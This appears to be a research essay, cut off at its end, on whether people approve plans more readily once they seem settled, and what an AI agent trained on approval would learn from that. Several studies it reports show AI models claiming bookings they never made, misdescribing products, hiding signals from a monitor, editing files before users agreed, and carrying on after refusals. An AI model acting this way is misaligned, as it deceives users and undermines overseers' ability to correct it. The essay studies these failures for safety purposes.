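People may not need to say anything to feel fairly treated. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, the students' opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but whether they spoke did not. A firm could add a comment box to its announcement, receive no comments, and still find that staff rate the process as fairer. If it added the box only to the version that described the move as decided, it could mistake the effect of the box for an effect of the date.

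The benefit may not last if people are repeatedly disappointed. In experiments in the late 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues found that people who could voice an opinion about unfair pay, but whose pay stayed unfair, sometimes felt worse treated than people who had no say. Folger called this the frustration effect, and it was more likely when participants learned that others also thought the pay unfair. People who are invited to comment expect their comments to matter, and if nothing changes after several invitations, they may decide that the consultation was a sham. Staff who compare notes after several ignored surveys would be in a similar position. Some laws avoid part of this problem by requiring organizations to consult while a decision is still open.

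Feeling fairly treated is different from liking the result. Folger and Konovsky (1989), in *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions*, surveyed 217 employees of an American factory about their most recent pay rise. Employees rated whether the amount was fair and how their supervisor had reached the decision, including whether they had been able to give their side and whether they could appeal. The fairness of the process better predicted their trust in their supervisor and commitment to the company, while the fairness of the amount better predicted their satisfaction with the rise.

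Employees who thought the process was fair were also somewhat more satisfied with the rise, even after the researchers accounted for the fairness of the amount. The survey covered one factory at one time, so it can't show that a fair process caused the satisfaction. Employees who already liked their supervisor, for example, may have rated everything about the decision more generously. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, add that the effect of a fair process varies with how well people did from the decision.

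A firm that asks "How satisfied are you with the database move?" after a good consultation can't tell whether the scores reflect the consultation or the move. An employee may give a high score because her manager listened to her for half an hour, even though she still expects to lose records on the 14th. The firm would need to ask separately whether she felt heard and whether she wants the move, and count only the second answer as approval of the plan.

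## How people approve the plans of AI agents today

An AI agent may ask its user for approval dozens of times in an afternoon, often after it has already done part of the work. Unlike staff told that their firm has scheduled a move, the user can usually stop the next step by clicking a button, but she may still approve almost everything.

No experiment seems to have tested whether people approve an agent's plan more readily when it looks decided. Recent studies measure how often people approve what agents propose, what they miss and when they want an agent to ask, but none randomly varied whether the same plan appeared settled or open. They therefore can't show how large approval inflation is for agents, but they give some idea of how much an approval is worth as evidence and weaken some explanations of why people approve so often.

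### When agents ask

An agent can ask at four points in its work, and refusing generally costs more the later it asks.

| When the agent asks | How settled the outcome looks | What a refusal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | Still a draft, though a polished one may suggest that someone has checked it | The time spent planning |
| Before each action | The approach is under way and only the next step is open | A delay, and any later steps that needed this one |
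| At a checkpoint | Part of the work exists | The steps since the first mistake |
| After the work is done | Finished | Up to the whole task, plus any effects that nobody can undo |

The middle column is inferred from how these systems work, because nobody seems to have asked users how settled each kind of request looks to them.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that asks for approval before it starts work. It shows the operator which samples it may use, its objective, its budget and its method, and nothing reaches the instrument until she clicks "Approve". If she clicks "Deny", the plan stays a draft that the agent can revise and submit again, so she loses no experimental work. Once she approves, the agent checks its later steps against the limits she approved and doesn't ask again.

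A plan is only a proposal if people read it before they see the result. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), researchers watched 12 people use a writing assistant that produced a plan and then a draft. Four read the plan first, while five concentrated on the draft. For those five, the plan was closer to a description of an existing text than to a proposal.

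Many agents ask for approval before individual actions. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined. They note that one request to reorganize a program's login code can lead to dozens of prompts. Refusing a prompt has little effect because it blocks only one command and the task continues.

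A refusal can seem less than final when an agent carries on after it. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about turning down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a new approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals. This is a single account, and an agent that finds a harmless alternative is doing what most users want.

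People may soon answer fewer of these requests. In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an agent whose action is blocked is told to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person. Some requests will therefore arrive late, when more of the work depends on the answer.

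At a checkpoint, the agent pauses so the user can review several steps together. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints with a single review at the end. The 48 participants supervised agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The agent made a mistake in six of each participant's seven trials. The participant had to find the first wrong step, and the agent then redid everything from there.

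The shopping task shows why late reviews waste time. It had eight steps, each of which took 20 seconds to redo. If the agent went wrong at step 2 and the user noticed only after step 8, the agent had to redo seven steps, which took 140 seconds. With a checkpoint after step 4, it would have had to redo only three, which would have taken 60 seconds.

Checkpoints reduced the average time for a task from 265 to 229 seconds. Most of the benefit came from tasks with early mistakes, where checkpoints cut the time by about 29%. When the mistake came late, they made the task slightly slower. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred checkpoints and 7 preferred a single review at the end. However, Zhou and colleagues had participants correct the mistakes, so the study shows how much time is lost by refusing late, but not whether that loss leads people to accept poor work. Participants also encountered mistakes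 in most trials, so they had more reason to want checkpoints than users of a reliable agent would.

Many people review only finished work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they check the result once the agent has finished, and 40% said they sometimes let it run with little monitoring.

Asking for approval only after the work is done changes the question a reviewer is answering. Suppose an agent has moved a firm's customer records, and the user slightly prefers a different layout. She would have asked for it before the work started, but getting it now would mean running the whole move again. She sensibly approves because the better layout isn't worth a second move, not because she has come to like this one or thinks objecting is futile. If the firm takes her approval to mean that she prefers this layout, it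 will be wrong, even though nothing has distorted her judgment.

Sometimes a refusal comes too late to help. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. They classified 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Among the incidents and attacks where they could tell whether recovery was possible, the damage was impossible to repair fully in 40%, took substantial effort to repair in 29% and was easy to repair in 31%. People are more likely to report serious damage than minor damage, so these percentages don't apply to agents' mistakes in general.

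Finished work can still be reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The user can review the complete result and reject it without losing the original files, although no file system can undo a password leak.

### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic engineering post reported 93%, but the two figures may not cover the same prompts, so approval may not have risen. Neither figure includes actions that users allow without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off, and about half of command-line users have written rules that allow some commands in advance.

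Nearly all the commands people see may be safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that they are careless. To test whether they are, a researcher has to include a dangerous command. Anthropic had a research firm do this in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

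The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the automated check the default. But even if developers at work caught these commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

People did considerably better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, which Yan calls "overreach".

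One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Action beyond the task | Approved when participants reviewed everything | Approved after automated review | Approved under participants' own "ask" rules |
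|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Across all three groups, participants approved 371 of 745 requests to take actions that overreached, or about half. In the group that set rules, participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead, but this figure leaves out the actions they refused. Approving an action that overreached wasn't always a mistake, since someone might be glad to have the assistant confirm a flight.

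The higher approval in the group with rules is harder to explain. Those who chose "never" for a category didn't see its requests, so the people who did see them were probably more permissive. But that can't be the whole explanation, because even after counting every action that a "never" rule blocked, 60% of overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Yan had also recruited some of the group later, without random assignment, but the gap was just as large among participants from the first, randomized round. The experiment doesn't show why approval was higher, but perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already dealt with the risks.

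These two studies also give a rough idea of what an approval is worth as evidence. Yan's participants who reviewed everything approved 94% of necessary actions and 40% of overreach. Suppose an observer thinks a proposed action is equally likely to be one or the other. After learning that one of these participants approved it, the observer should be 70% confident that it was necessary:

0.94 / (0.94 + 0.40) ≈ 0.70

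Suppose an observer thinks a command is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Even if Anthropic's testers approved every safe command, a tester's approval should raise the observer's confidence that the command was safe only from 50% to 54%, because 1 / (1 + 0.864) ≈ 0.54. In practice most commands are safe, so the observer would start out much more confident, but the approval would still add very little.

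### Why people approve so much

Some of the approval is deserved. Yan's participants were right to allow most of what the assistant needed to do. But 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous proposal, so people don't approve proposals only because they are good.

The usual explanation is *approval fatigue*, paying less attention to requests after answering many of them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some code and read none of it. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

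Fatigue during a session is unlikely to be the main cause, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. It seems to have made poor reviewing worse. Part of the later decline might also reflect which testers remained, since those who click through prompts quickly may reach the fiftieth more often. However, some testers may have arrived with habits from months of answering similar prompts, which a fresh session wouldn't remove.

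*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests several ways to tell whether reviewers approve plans because they are tired or because the plans are good. Reviewers may be getting tired if they spend less time on each request but approve just as many, or if they disagree less as the agent's work grows more complex. Planted errors provide more direct evidence, because a reviewer who misses one has approved a plan that was known to be flawed.

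Fatigue may also lead people to stop reviewing requests before a harmful one arrives. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, which the researchers attribute to the number of prompts users would otherwise have to answer. No one reviewed the harmful action in those cases, so they provide little evidence of how people judge requests they read.

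In 31 reports, some of which also fall into the other group, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but its effects depend on what the script contains. Even a fresh and suspicious reviewer could easily approve it.

The difference between Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers fits this explanation. Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "Read your recent bank transactions" and refused about 60% of overreaching actions when they reviewed everything, while the testers read commands and refused 14% of the dangerous ones planted among them. But Yan's participants also answered far fewer requests and judged a different kind of action. And if the planted commands were as clearly dangerous as Anthropic describes, professional testers who read them should have understood the risk.

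*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) has a design that can isolate the problem better. It divided 80 volunteers among four interfaces, and each volunteer made 12 decisions about an agent's requests. Two of the interfaces contained the same facts, but one listed the agent's earlier actions by time and the other linked them to show what they would add up to. If people who see the linked version refuse more unsafe requests without refusing more legitimate ones, people who see the list must have trouble judging the requests, since there is no obvious reason for the groups to differ in tiredness or trust. With 20 people per interface, though, only a large difference would be clear.

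People can feel better able to judge a plan without understanding it better. *Waypoint* (2026) tested a format for coding agents' plans that highlights decisions and lets users comment on, edit or reject parts. The 16 participants were more willing to let the agent carry out a plan in this format than in the comparison format (an average rating of 3.88 against 3.38, p = .035), and 15 of them said it gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. Their scores on a comprehension quiz did not differ significantly between the two formats. With so few participants, the quiz may have missed a real improvement. But if there was no improvement, the new format made people more willing to approve plans they understood no better, and a manager who saw only the approvals would not know this.

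Trust in the agent could also produce high approval. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57% said they were more likely to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker, and 32% watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Relying on experience in this way can be reasonable, and it becomes a bias only if people trust the agent more than its record justifies. Their trust is also conditional, since 63% of the wider sample had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. None of these studies presented the same request as coming from an agent or from a colleague, which would let a researcher measure the effect of trust separately.

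Presumed futility has the least support. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed mostly attributed hasty approval to familiarity, the number of requests and deadlines, not to a belief that refusing was pointless. Yan's participants reported feeling in control whichever system they used, and they refused about half of the overreach they saw. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests they think rejection has an effect.

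But none of these studies looked for presumed futility directly. A researcher could test for it by asking people who approved a dangerous command whether they had noticed the danger. Those who missed it were tired, trusting or unable to judge it. Those who noticed and approved anyway would need another reason, such as believing that the agent would get the same result some other way. The practitioner whose agent carried on after several refusals would be likely to believe this.

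### Whether looking settled adds to approval

Anthropic's figures show that Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. Plans come before the work and many prompts come during it, so the difference could arise because people object less once an outcome looks settled. But the rates would probably differ even without that effect, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a command to run some tests, and a user may reject a plan simply to get a better version.

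Before the simulated day in Yan's study, participants said whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. When people who had answered "never" later received a request to do that very thing, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. Saying no may have been harder once the assistant was partway through their day, or the actual request, with its price or recipient, may have seemed less alarming than the general idea. The figure overstates how often people changed their minds, because only those who had since chosen an "ask" rule for that kind of action saw the request.

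Wei Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, came closer to testing a fait accompli. In an experiment with 360 participants, an AI assistant that was supposed to write a cancellation letter gave some of them a letter asking for a suspension instead. Three-quarters of this group sent it, including 11 people whose final stated intention was to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction, fewer people sent a letter, but the letters they sent followed the instruction.

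Those 11 said they still did not favor suspension. Some of the others may have rationalized, adjusting what they wanted to fit what they had done, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments came to prefer a face they had originally rejected. But they may also have decided suspension was a better idea after reading the letter, or not noticed the switch, and neither would be rationalization. To find out whether presenting a finished letter made a difference, a researcher would have to propose the same suspension to one group as a suggestion and to another as a letter ready to send.

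## What a system trained on approval would learn

If people accept a finished letter more readily than a suggested one, training an AI assistant on their approval could teach it to finish the letter before asking. This could happen without the assistant intending to deceive, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whatever the reason for the score.

### Plan A and plan B

In an invented example, an AI agent can reorganize a firm's files in two ways. Plan A sorts them by customer and needs a password, so the agent has to ask before starting. Plan B sorts them by date, and the agent can start right away. If reviewers judged both plans before either had begun, 70% would approve A and 55% would approve B. Suppose approval of a plan rises by 20 percentage points once it has begun.

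| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval if the plan is open | 70% | 55% |
| Can the agent start before asking? | No | Yes |
| Approval when the agent asks | 70% | 75% |

The developer gives the agent a reward of 1 when a reviewer approves and 0 when a reviewer refuses. At first the agent tries each plan half the time, so its average reward is 0.725. A common training method makes an action more likely when its reward is above the average and less likely when its reward is below it. B earns 0.025 more than the average and A earns 0.025 less, so each round of training shifts the agent towards B, until it hardly ever proposes A.

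If reviewers had judged the agent's plans before anything was decided, approval would have fallen from an average of 62.5% to 55%. The developer instead sees approval rise from 72.5% to 75%, which looks like progress.

This can happen only if the agent controls when it asks or how it describes the plan, and if the developer measures approval after the agent has made that choice. If reviewers had judged both plans as proposals, A would have won. The inflation must also be real and, in this case, larger than the 15 points that separate the plans. With inflation of 10 points, B would score 65% and training would favour A. If people instead resisted plans that had already begun, B would score below 55% and the agent would learn to ask first.

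Control over wording would be enough for the agent to learn to distort approval. If it could describe A as already scheduled, and reviewers believed it, A might score 90%. The agent would then choose the plan that people prefer, but it would also have learned to tell them that the decision had already been made.

Reviewers' reasons for the extra 20 points don't affect training, because every click on "approve" earns the agent the same reward. The size of the effect does matter, but the 20 points are an assumption.

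### When the system can change the judge

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the general problem. Researchers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, made up of a set of situations, the actions available, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward for every step. A single fixed function determines the reward, as if people's judgments never changed.

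Carroll and colleagues replace that function with a family of them, one for each "cognitive state" a person might be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges the system, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can now change the person as well as the world:

P(next situation, next cognitive state | situation, cognitive state, action)

In a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, one action can have several scores. A reviewer might rate plan B at 4 out of 10 when she thinks the filing system is still undecided, and at 6 once she thinks it is settled.

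In their main example, a system chooses at each step whether to show a man called Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and he gives the first one a score of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later one +100. Over three steps, the scores add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If the system maximizes the sum of his scores and plans at least three steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him.

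The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, and the converted Bob would want the system to always show it. No policy is best for both, so a designer has to decide whose judgment counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide.

| Judgments the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's judgment at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they give higher ratings later |
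| The person's final judgment | Rewards influence even more freely, because earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's initial judgment | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The judgments the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve their views beyond that, and can still reward influence |
| The judgment at each moment, as long as the system doesn't alter how the person's views develop | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |
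| Only the judgment of the very next step | Still rewards influence that works immediately, and limits what the system can do |
| One set of judgments that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Every judgment the person could come to hold, none of which may rate the system worse than doing nothing | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

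Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to using final judgments, because annotators rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Plan B wins for the same reason. The reviewers judge it after the agent has started, and what they would have said earlier doesn't count.

Using initial judgments would solve the problem in the filing example, since A would win by 70 to 55. But it would ignore anything that reviewers learned later, such as a fault that appears only when a plan is running. And if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system first asked him, the system would keep him one, even if he later had doubts.

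A system guided by initial judgments can also change people in ways they regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. A system guided by his original ambition would urge him to become a poet and then to remain one, however unhappy he was.

The most cautious of the eight rules is their own proposal. It allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. It then selects a passing policy that can't be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. A tutor might pass if the student would welcome the lessons both before and after them. Only doing nothing passes in Bob's case. Plan B would also fail for any reviewer who preferred the old filing system until the agent began replacing it.

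Researchers have disagreed about whether a system influences people less if it plans only a short way ahead. Carroll and colleagues show that this depends on when the influence is rewarded. Converting Bob takes three steps to become worthwhile, so a system that looked only two steps ahead would have no reason to do it. But clickbait gets a click at once and loses the reader's trust later, so a system that looks further ahead has more reason to avoid it. Planning less far ahead wouldn't remove the incentive to start plan B, because the reward comes as soon as the reviewer answers.

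Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome, so the mathematics alone can't determine which influence is acceptable. That leaves designers with the question philosophers disagree about in debates over adaptive preferences. The model also represents a person as having only one judgment at a time, so it doesn't distinguish a reviewer who has come to like plan B from one who still dislikes it but says yes.

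Later work builds on these results. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not necessarily bad, so designers should consider how those preferences develop. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticizes methods that aim at a fixed set of values or a user's current preferences, because people and societies change.

### What models have learned from feedback

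No study seems to have found a model that learned to present plans as settled because doing so raised approval. But several experiments and incidents show that training on feedback can teach models to win approval without doing better work.

The closest evidence comes from simulations by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Over several rounds, they had a small language model talk to simulated users and trained it on the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users asked the model to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool always returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to react badly if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that it had made the booking. It also learned to talk some users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really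 wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

The experiment shows a model learning to lie about its results, but it provides no evidence that users like an outcome more because it is final. The model's false report of a completed booking resembles a fait accompli, but these users approved because they had asked for a booking and believed they had one.

Williams and colleagues also found that harmful behaviour can be hard to detect. In a simulated therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging things like drug use. The model learned to recognize those users from clues about their character and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. When a second model removed problematic conversations from the booking data, the first model stopped lying about bookings but steered more users away from booking. If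 approval inflation affects only a minority of reviewers, a model might similarly learn to start early only with them.

All the users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers designed many of these users to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions.

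Some evidence comes from real products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a model to earn "Love" reactions. Messages that received them often contained phrases like "bye, sending love!", which the model began to overuse. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate training and to 2.8% with aggressive training. A phrase like "I've already started" could spread the same way if it tended to appear in messages that people approved.

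In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which OpenAI thought was one of several changes that may have contributed. The company concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

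A case from the coding company Cursor is more relevant to timing. In March 2026, Cursor reported on Composer, a coding model it trains on users' responses. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

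Composer learned to ask too much and the agent in the invented example learned to ask too late, but both learned when to act from how the developer set up the reward. Cursor discovered Composer's problem only because it was tracking how often the model edited code. A developer who tracked only approval would probably miss a shift from plan A to plan B.

Some current agents act before anyone has agreed. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and had a language model continue each one as the user, asking only questions. The agent had no instruction to change anything, but Kimi K3 edited files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the simulated user asked how feasible a change was, one agent called the change fully feasible and said it had already made it.

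These rates include some trivial edits. A person who checked ten of the sessions disagreed with the automated judge three times, each time over changes to comments or documents that didn't affect how the program ran. The audit doesn't establish why the agents acted early. Training on approval is one possibility, but Kimi's developer suspects training on long tasks, which could teach a model to keep going without any human feedback. Lim and Neo didn't test whether users are more likely to accept an edit that already exists.

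Agents may also leave out facts that would lead a user to object. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as cancelling a named person's flight reservation. The search results showed one reservation but listed the number of matches as two. Of 36 older agents, 23 went ahead in more than half of their runs. The newest Claude and GPT models looked up the second reservation and never cancelled either.

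When the researchers made the action reversible for 13 of the older agents, those that had held back acted more often. Acting first is easier to defend if the user can undo the result, but she needs to know there is something to check. Of the 12 agents that acted, 11 mentioned the doubt in no more than half of the runs when they did.

### Rewarding a forecast or a result

If the problem is that people judge plan B after it has begun, a developer could reward the agent for the approval people give beforehand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method that does something similar. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive later, so a model can learn to set up an easy success. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward and on a person's or model's forecast of how useful it will be:

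reward for an action = immediate reward + approval of its expected effects

The forecast must not depend on what happens after the action. The model can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea.

In one experiment, a model had to judge loan applications without considering nationality. It first rewrote each application, with a monitor penalizing any mention of nationality, and then decided using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time, so the model could get more reward by using nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used the tone to make its decision. With MONA it didn't learn to do this, because the rewriting step received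 no reward from the later decision.

Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the forecast with a measured result. They passed the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and rewarded the rewriting according to how good the copy's decision was. The hidden signals came back, so in this experiment, making approval depend on outcomes removed the protection.

For the filing example, this supports collecting reviewers' answers before the agent does anything. But MONA doesn't remove the incentive to influence the approver within a single step, as an agent can by writing "we have scheduled this for the 14th" in its request. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still earn approval by making a rater expect good results, and that the method can't fix sycophancy. MONA would also prevent a model from learning good strategies that people don't understand in advance, and its inventors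 don't recommend it for today's systems.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make a serious case for the opposite approach in *RLHS*. They argue that people who judge advice on the spot have to guess how it will turn out, and a model can earn good ratings by making them too optimistic. They trained shopping assistants using simulated customers. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the assistant for information about three products. A purchase that missed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price.

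When customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the value of their purchases fell below zero. One assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. When customers learned the simulated result of their purchase before rating the assistant, both their satisfaction and the value of their purchases rose. In a later study, real people also did better with assistants trained on these delayed ratings.

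The two approaches can be combined. Seeing a result can inform people, but living with it can also make them adapt to it. Liang and colleagues' method simulates the result, so nobody has to live with a bad television. A firm could show reviewers a simulation of both filing systems before either plan starts. They would learn something about how each would work without having to consider what it would take to reverse it.

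Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment still gives reason for caution, since a capable model might do well in a simulation in ways that no reviewer would notice. Liang and colleagues try to prevent one form of this by keeping the simulator's predictions independent of what the assistant tells the customer, so that a favorable description can't improve the simulated product. Neither team tested whether people react to a simulated result as they would to a real one that is still reversible.

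### Whether there was a preference to begin with

Asking people earlier helps only if they have a view to report. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into genuine preferences, preferences constructed on the spot, non-attitudes (answers with no opinion behind them), and measurement artifacts (answers caused by a problem with the task, such as a misread question).

They propose four tests to help tell these apart: repeating a question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and asking different questions about the same value. The more consistent someone's answers are, the more likely the person has a genuine preference.

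They applied the first test by looking for people who had rated exactly the same exchange more than once and changed their score by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 44 cases and classified 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artifacts and 2%, a single case, as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

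The researchers selected cases in which people had contradicted themselves, so those percentages don't mean that only 2% of all annotations are genuine. The line between the first two types also depends partly on definition. Ghafouri and colleagues call an unstable answer a constructed preference if the content gives people a plausible reason to have an opinion, and a non-attitude if it doesn't, as with a greeting.

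Rewording also changed people's ratings. One annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm, and an equivalent request in different technical language at 0. Of 281 pairs of ratings for prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

Averaging many ratings tends to cancel out random errors, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that these errors did not cancel out. The more consistent half of annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, which is why removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this gap may be due to the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

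People's considered moral judgments also vary from day to day. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Their results cover 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

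Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time and rely more on the factor they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues note that these participants may have worked out what they thought, or may have been tired. A developer should presumably follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but the choices look the same in both cases. Models trained to predict participants' answers had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones.

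Unstable answers give an agent another way to gain approval. Suppose a reviewer says yes to a plan 20% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last. An agent that asks up to three times, stopping at the first yes, has a 49% chance of approval (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). If the developer rewards only the final answer, training will favour asking again after a no.

Tests for unstable answers might not detect approval inflation. If every reviewer reliably rates plan B higher once it has started, they will all seem consistent when a researcher repeats the question a week later or changes the order of the options. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own tests, which a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass. Removing inconsistent reviewers or recruiting more reviewers wouldn't correct a bias that everyone shares, because the error would be the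 same in every answer.

The rewording test comes closest to detecting this bias, but it compares sentences that mean the same thing, and "I could sort the files by date" differs in meaning from "I have started sorting the files by date". A developer would have to measure approval inflation directly to find the bias. Until then, they can't rely on a reward model trained on human answers to distinguish a better plan from one the agent has merely begun.

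## Legal rules against consulting after the decision

Developers who want undistorted answers have to ask people before a plan is settled. Courts have spent decades deciding whether public bodies did this, because people affected by a school closure or a new power line often complain that the authority consulted them after it had made its decision. Judges can't directly observe what an official was thinking, so they look for evidence in contracts, letters and dates. The resulting rules bind public bodies and don't cover a firm's survey of its staff or an AI agent's request for permission, but the same kinds of evidence exist for AI plans.

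### The Gunning criteria

In 1985 an English judge cancelled a decision by Brent council in London to close two schools, because the council had not consulted parents properly. He accepted four requirements that the barrister Stephen Sedley had put to him. Lawyers call them the Gunning criteria, after the case:

1. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently.
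3. It must allow enough time.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides.

A proposal can be "formative" even if the authority already has a plan. Goudie's *Consultation* (2025) describes a challenge to the English schools inspectorate in which the judge pointed out that people need a specific proposal to respond to.

English courts allow *predisposition*, a preference the authority could still give up, but not *predetermination*, a closed mind. According to The Consultation Institute, a British training body, the Localism Act 2011 prevents courts from inferring a closed mind just because a councillor has already expressed a view, though other evidence can still lead them to find one. The institute shows how demanding the test is with a 2024 case in which the claimant relied on preparatory work the government had done before its consultation ended.

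If a challenge succeeds, the court can cancel the decision, and the authority may have to consult again. But English law imposes no general duty to consult. The duty usually comes from a statute, a promise or an established practice. *Seeking views on “sufficiently crystallised” proposals will not always engage Gunning requirements* (2025) reports a 2025 Court of Appeal ruling that an authority doesn't necessarily have to meet the Gunning criteria when it voluntarily asks an affected group for its views.

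### A cut that looked inevitable

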